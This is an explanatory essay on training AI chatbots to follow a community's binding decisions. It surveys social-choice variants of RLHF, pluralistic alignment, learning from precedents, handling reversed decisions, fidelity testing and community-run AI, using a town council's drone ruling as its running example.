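*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a change to RLHF that avoids some of this, called reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). In one version, every member of a jury ranks the possible replies to a prompt. The developer openly chooses a voting rule that combines these rankings into one, and the reward model learns only from that collective ranking.

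The choice of voting rule can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, option C wins under the Borda count. Option A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and recounts. Option B wins under ranked pairs, which in this case breaks a cycle of majorities by dropping the narrowest one.

The other version predicts ratings from people's characteristics. A model $\psi$ learns how a person with features $f$ would rate reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer then draws $N$ sets of features to represent everyone the system will affect, and combines the predicted ratings with a formula $W$:

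$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\dots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest dropping the reward. Software could run a simulated election among the replies and train the model to imitate the winner, or run a new election each time a user asks a question.

These were proposals, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that developers still rarely use voting rules from social choice theory in RLHF. For an existing community, the jury version is more useful because a recorded decision can replace the formula's output. However, a recorded decision usually contains less than a full ranking. The town council chose the landing request over launching instructions and over a ban, but it never said which of the two rejected replies was worse, so the developer should train only on the two comparisons the council made. The version based on features estimates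 what people like the councillors would say, which is unnecessary if the councillors have already decided.

### Which kind of pluralism can follow a decision

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to serve people with differing values:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
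- Steerable pluralism: when someone tells the model to adopt a perspective, its answer faithfully reflects that perspective.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Only steerable pluralism lets a model reliably follow a binding decision, and only if the developer steers the model with the decision itself. For example, the developer can instruct the model to answer as the council has decided, which refers to a record. If the model is instead told to answer like a resident of the town, it will base its answers on a typical resident, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

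A distributional model would keep giving the rejected replies in proportion to how many people prefer them. Sorensen and colleagues note that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. An Overton model would list the adopted reply beside the rejected ones, as though the question were still open. Both kinds are useful before a decision, when a resident preparing for a meeting needs to know the options and a chair may want to know how opinion divides.

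*Whose Alignment?* (2026) takes a similar view of organisations and places their differences mostly under steerable pluralism. It adds that the model should adopt an organisation's policy, not just copy the outputs the policy usually produces.

### Training for several groups at once

Most methods for serving several groups start from individual labels, not group decisions. They either use known categories of raters or infer the groups from the labels.

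MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a reward $r_u$ to the labels from each group $u$. It then trains the policy for whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_0)\Big\}$$

Here $D$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. In one version of the drone vote, six people value launching instructions (A) at 0.6 and a request to land when the families walk (B) at 0.5, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. Without the drift penalty, this method gives A 45% of the time. Compared with always giving B, this raises the average value for the six from 0.50 to about 0.55 and lowers it for the four from 1 to about 0.55, because the method counts only the value for the worst-off group. The method also needs a common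 scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons alone don't provide, so an arbitrary shift in one group's scores can change which group appears worst off.

The method can fail the small minorities it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's, because a smaller group provided too few labels to train an accurate reward model. The paper's alternative learns a set of features from everyone's labels, then learns only how each group weights those features. It improved win rates by up to 20%. This helps a small community if its values overlap with other people's, but other people's labels may not help with an unusual concern such as the privacy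 of a ceremony.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which tries to give each reply a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first, without needing group labels. Everyone who ranks a reply first prefers it to every other reply, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest pairwise win rate. The method scales these lowest win rates to add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities. In the original drone vote they are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for a ban (C), so the chatbot gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, exactly matching the shares of first choices.

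Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF and Nash learning picked films that people preferred to a random one about 78% and 77% of the time, but gave no chance to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional method scored 60%, but its worst-treated film got on average 49% of its proportional share. The method has another setting that trades popularity against proportionality. Kim and colleagues proved that no method can both guarantee every first choice a minimum fraction of its share and always give the reply that beats all others by majority. A council bound by majority rule therefore can't use proportional training for questions it has decided.

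*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small ensemble. For any two replies, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher, $\hat p$, should equal the share of people who prefer it, $p^*$. Training minimizes the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$. For the drone vote, a model with weight 0.6 that ranks A-B-C and another with weight 0.4 that ranks B-C-A would together match every comparison. A developer can then show users the ensemble's different answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random by weight.

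Halpern and colleagues found that, on four datasets, ensembles of two to four models predicted vote shares on new prompts better than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. This baseline is easy to beat because it predicts a unanimous vote on every pair, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split. They add that, for highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer may be better than a calibrated range of opinions.

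The ensemble's members also may not correspond to any real group. Suppose people divide evenly on every pair of three replies. Half of them might rank A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, so that nobody puts B first. Or half might rank B-A-C and the other half C-A-B, so that half put B first. The pairwise comparisons are identical in both cases, so software cannot identify from them which factions exist or which of them have met.

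Community-specific models are each trained for one named community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which a base model works with several of these models and a further model summarises their outputs. The summary could obscure a binding decision, so a question within one council's authority should go to that council's model alone. Conitzer and colleagues compare separate AI systems to a dinner party that splits up because its members want different restaurants. They warn that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that a government may need one system for everybody.

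The data for such models rarely consist of decisions either. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well models infer a community's norms, mainly from Reddit, and finds that current models have limited ability to do so. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) uses no preference labels and instead trains a model towards the kinds of posts that a community has accepted, on the theory that accepted posts resemble one another and rejected ones are scattered. Human annotators and subject experts preferred its replies to those of more conventionally trained or prompted models. But a post may survive because no moderator saw it, so this method has the same weakness as a rule that counts silence as agreement.

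| Method | Where the groups come from | Reply to drone pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group | Known categories or clusters of raters | A 45% of the time, B 55%, given the values above |
| Population-proportional | Inferred limits on each reply's first-choice share | A 60%, B 40% |
| Pairwise calibrated ensemble | None, only reward models that fit the vote shares | A 60%, B 40%, if it picks a model at random |
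| Community-specific model | A named community | The council's reply every time, if it has learned the decision |

### Learning from a few dozen decisions

Halpern and colleagues used datasets containing between about 3,200 and 263,000 comparisons. A council that settled one question every fortnight would take more than a century to reach 3,200. With only 40 decisions, a reward model that weighs 1,000 features of a reply can usually fit every decision perfectly in infinitely many ways, and these fits may predict different answers to the next question. A language model could rewrite one decision as hundreds of training prompts, which would help the chatbot recognise differently worded questions about drones. But the prompts would still contain only one decision, and any rewrite that changed something important would describe a case the council had not decided.

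Some communities have larger archives. Wikipedia editors discuss each article nominated for deletion for a week, and then an administrator closes the discussion and decides the outcome. *WiDe-analysis* (2024) reports that a small language model trained on these discussions predicted outcomes notably better than GPT-4o given a few examples. However, these models read the discussion before predicting its outcome, so they learned to recognise what a group had decided, which is easier than anticipating what it would decide about a new article.

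A model can also use past cases without being trained on them, if software finds the ones most similar to a new question and gives them to the model along with it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this with two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice and a confidence level instead of text. One of its datasets, PluRule, pairs Reddit comments that broke a community's rule with comments from the same discussion that did not. The model has to identify which rule, if any, a comment broke. In six large communities, Jev was right 52.7% of the time when given only the rules and 65.1% when also given the five most similar past cases. Laya's accuracy fell slightly with the cases, from 38.1% to 36.7%. A community therefore has to test whether past cases help its own chatbot.

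Past cases can also mislead a model. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models borderline requests for refunds and insurance payments, each with a written policy and three near-identical past cases. In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours before an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked "deny". When the researchers changed only those decisions to "approve", it approved the refund in all six. Across models and policies, this change raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points.

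The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about as large for requests that human judges would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it was not just a correction of DeepSeek's errors. In the town, a slightly noisy drone might look worse than it should if the three nearest precedents all concern silent ones. Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek wavered, so decisions on clear requests should shift less.

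The council's reasons can show which similarities between cases matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that judges have to balance competing interests when rules and precedents don't settle a case. It also says that values play a greater role when a new case differs from earlier ones in important ways. When a community's chatbot gets such a case, it should give the fallback answer and send the question to the group.

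Choosing which questions to send is difficult. Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 in 45% of the cases from the six communities, and got 79.5% of these right. If moderators had judged the rest, they would still have had more than half of the cases to do, and about a fifth of Jev's judgments would have been wrong. Laya was that confident in only 2% of cases. A council can't meet about every uncertain question, but it could sort the questions into types and decide one example of each, starting with the types that visitors ask about most often or where a wrong answer from the chatbot would do the most harm.

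### When a user disagrees with the group

A trained chatbot must apply each decision only where and when it holds. The council can settle what the chatbot says about flying over the procession, but it has no authority over a visitor who wants to fly above a private farm the following week. If the training examples cover only the procession, the model may learn that this town dislikes drones. Pairs of questions that differ only in place or date can teach it the limits of the council's authority. A developer who trains one shared model on the decision also risks giving the council's answer to people in other towns. Using an adapter or retrieved cases instead can restrict the decision to where it applies.

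The group should also say which of its decisions users may override. The council might let a visitor switch off its formal style of address but not its request to land. If a pilot calls the request silly and asks how to keep filming after the band stops, the chatbot should repeat the request, explain that it comes from the council and tell the pilot how to object. It should not present the request as a law. On questions the council has left to visitors, such as which part of the parade to film, the chatbot should follow the visitor's wishes.

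### After the group changes its mind

Suppose the council reverses its decision next year and asks visitors to leave drones at home. If the chatbot reads the decisions each time it answers, the developer can replace the record in minutes. If the decision was trained into the model's weights, adding new examples may not be enough. With 100 old examples in favour of the landing request and 20 new ones in favour of a ban, a Bradley–Terry model would still predict that the landing request wins 83% of the time. The developer should remove the old examples and retrain the adapter from the unchanged main model.

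The refund experiment suggests that old cases in a database can do as much damage as old training data. Yao and colleagues considered having a model decide each stored case again from its facts before anyone uses the case as a precedent. This may suit a shop whose written rules settle most refunds, but in a town it would replace the council's decisions with the model's. It is safer for a town to check the database against the council's minutes.

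*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) sets out two ways for a legal precedent to lose its force. A court with the power to do so may overrule it, or the court that made it may have ignored a binding precedent without authority to do so. A community's database could similarly record which body made each decision, whether it is still in force and what replaced it. If a subcommittee approves drones after the full council has banned them, the newer entry shouldn't automatically override the ban. The developer should also look for other decisions that relied on the reversed one and ask the council whether they still stand.

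### How well models have followed community rules

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of whether a model can follow a community's rules just by reading them, in this case Wikipedia's neutrality policy. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, all in versions from early 2024 or before, classified 300 passages as biased or neutral. Half were biased edits and half were neutral rewrites by Wikipedia editors. The models were right at most 64% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Supplying the full policy or ten examples made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased and Mistral-Medium too few.

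GPT-4 did better at rewriting passages that an editor had already marked as biased. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. In one case, an editor deleted the single word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 changed much of the sentence. Even so, when 147 crowd workers compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they judged GPT-4's more neutral about 70% of the time. A developer who asked only these crowd workers might have concluded that GPT-4 followed the policy better than Wikipedia's editors. In some cases it arguably did, for example when an editor left in the word "gimmick". The editors' rewrites are also an imperfect standard, because each was made by a single editor rather than by Wikipedia as a group.

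Those models are now old, and newer results are mixed. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on editors' own neutrality edits have generally performed well on Wikipedia, but advises care in using them elsewhere. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) still found language models' writing too positive or promotional. Mazzoni and Failla report that GPT-5.2 was right 57.7% of the time at best on PluRule's test set, where always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

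Written rules may be part of the problem. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) notes that many Reddit communities have a rule such as "Be civil" but enforce it differently, and that their written rules rarely contain all the criteria moderators use. Interpreting the written rules more accurately would not reveal the missing criteria.

### Tests of fidelity

Developers should therefore compare a model's answers with the group's decisions, not with outsiders' opinions of the model's answers. The most direct way is to hold back some decisions from training and check whether the model reaches them. With few decisions, the result will be imprecise. If a model gets eight of ten right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A town with 40 decisions could train on 39, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each decision, which is practical with retrieved cases or a small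 adapter. The developer should also report how well a fixed answer would do. If the council told visitors to ask the families first in eight of the ten cases, a chatbot that always gives that answer would score 80%.

Changing small details in precedents can show whether the model has learned which details matter to the council. The council picks a decided case and names one detail that would change its answer and one that would not. In the drone case, moving the flight to the day after the procession should remove the landing request, while changing the pilot's age should make no difference. The developer can also reverse a recorded decision, as Yao and colleagues did, to test whether the model is using the precedent. The model's answer should then change for a near-identical case, but not for a case that differs in a way the council considers decisive.

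A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* found that, in one field, models had similar output accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's decision process. Tests can reveal this problem if they include cases where different reasons lead to different answers, such as the silent camera on a pole. A model that hasn't learned which reason applied may get every drone question right and still give visitors with cameras the wrong answer.

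Questions that the group has left open need their own score, because a good overall score can hide poor results on them. On PluRule, Jev was right 58.3% of the time when given past cases without the written rules, but it identified only 26.5% of actual violations, and most of its correct answers were findings of no violation. A town chatbot could similarly look reliable because it answers ordinary questions well, even if it invents council decisions. The test should count these inventions separately from unnecessary referrals to the council office.

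Finally, the group should ratify the model's behaviour as well as the text behind it. Members would read conversations they did not help write and approve or reject the model under their usual decision rule. A random sample can miss rare failures. If the model breaks a decision in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no example, and members would have to read about 150 to be 95% sure of seeing one. The sample should therefore include difficult questions chosen by the developer and by critics of the decision. Approval should cover only the version that members saw, so an update to the main model would need a new vote.

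### Systems that a community runs itself

A community could avoid depending on a distant developer by running its own AI system. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, propose a way to do this in *6-Pack of Care*. Their plan, Civic AI, consists of many small AI systems called Kami, each of which a neighbourhood, school or union could own, inspect, correct and switch off. Its six principles are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. These principles are meant to settle practical questions such as who can object, who must answer, what the system logs and what happens after a failure. Tang and Green present Civic AI as a supplement to the work of aligning the most powerful models.

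Much of this is still a proposal, although people can already set up a Kami on a laptop. The project's main real-world example is a public assembly that helped Taiwan respond to scam advertisements made with AI. The assembly is evidence that public consultation can inform policy, but it doesn't test whether a Kami learns a community's decisions or follows them better than a general chatbot would. The project also argues that small, specialised systems are easier to govern. This is plausible, but a small model may be worse at applying a precedent to a new case.

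Tang and Green acknowledge that "local scope is a design choice, not proof of community control". If one resident sets up the town's Kami and is the only person who can change its records, the town has a local chatbot that the council doesn't control. The council would need its own access to the records, someone with the authority to switch the system off, and the same tests it would demand from an outside developer.
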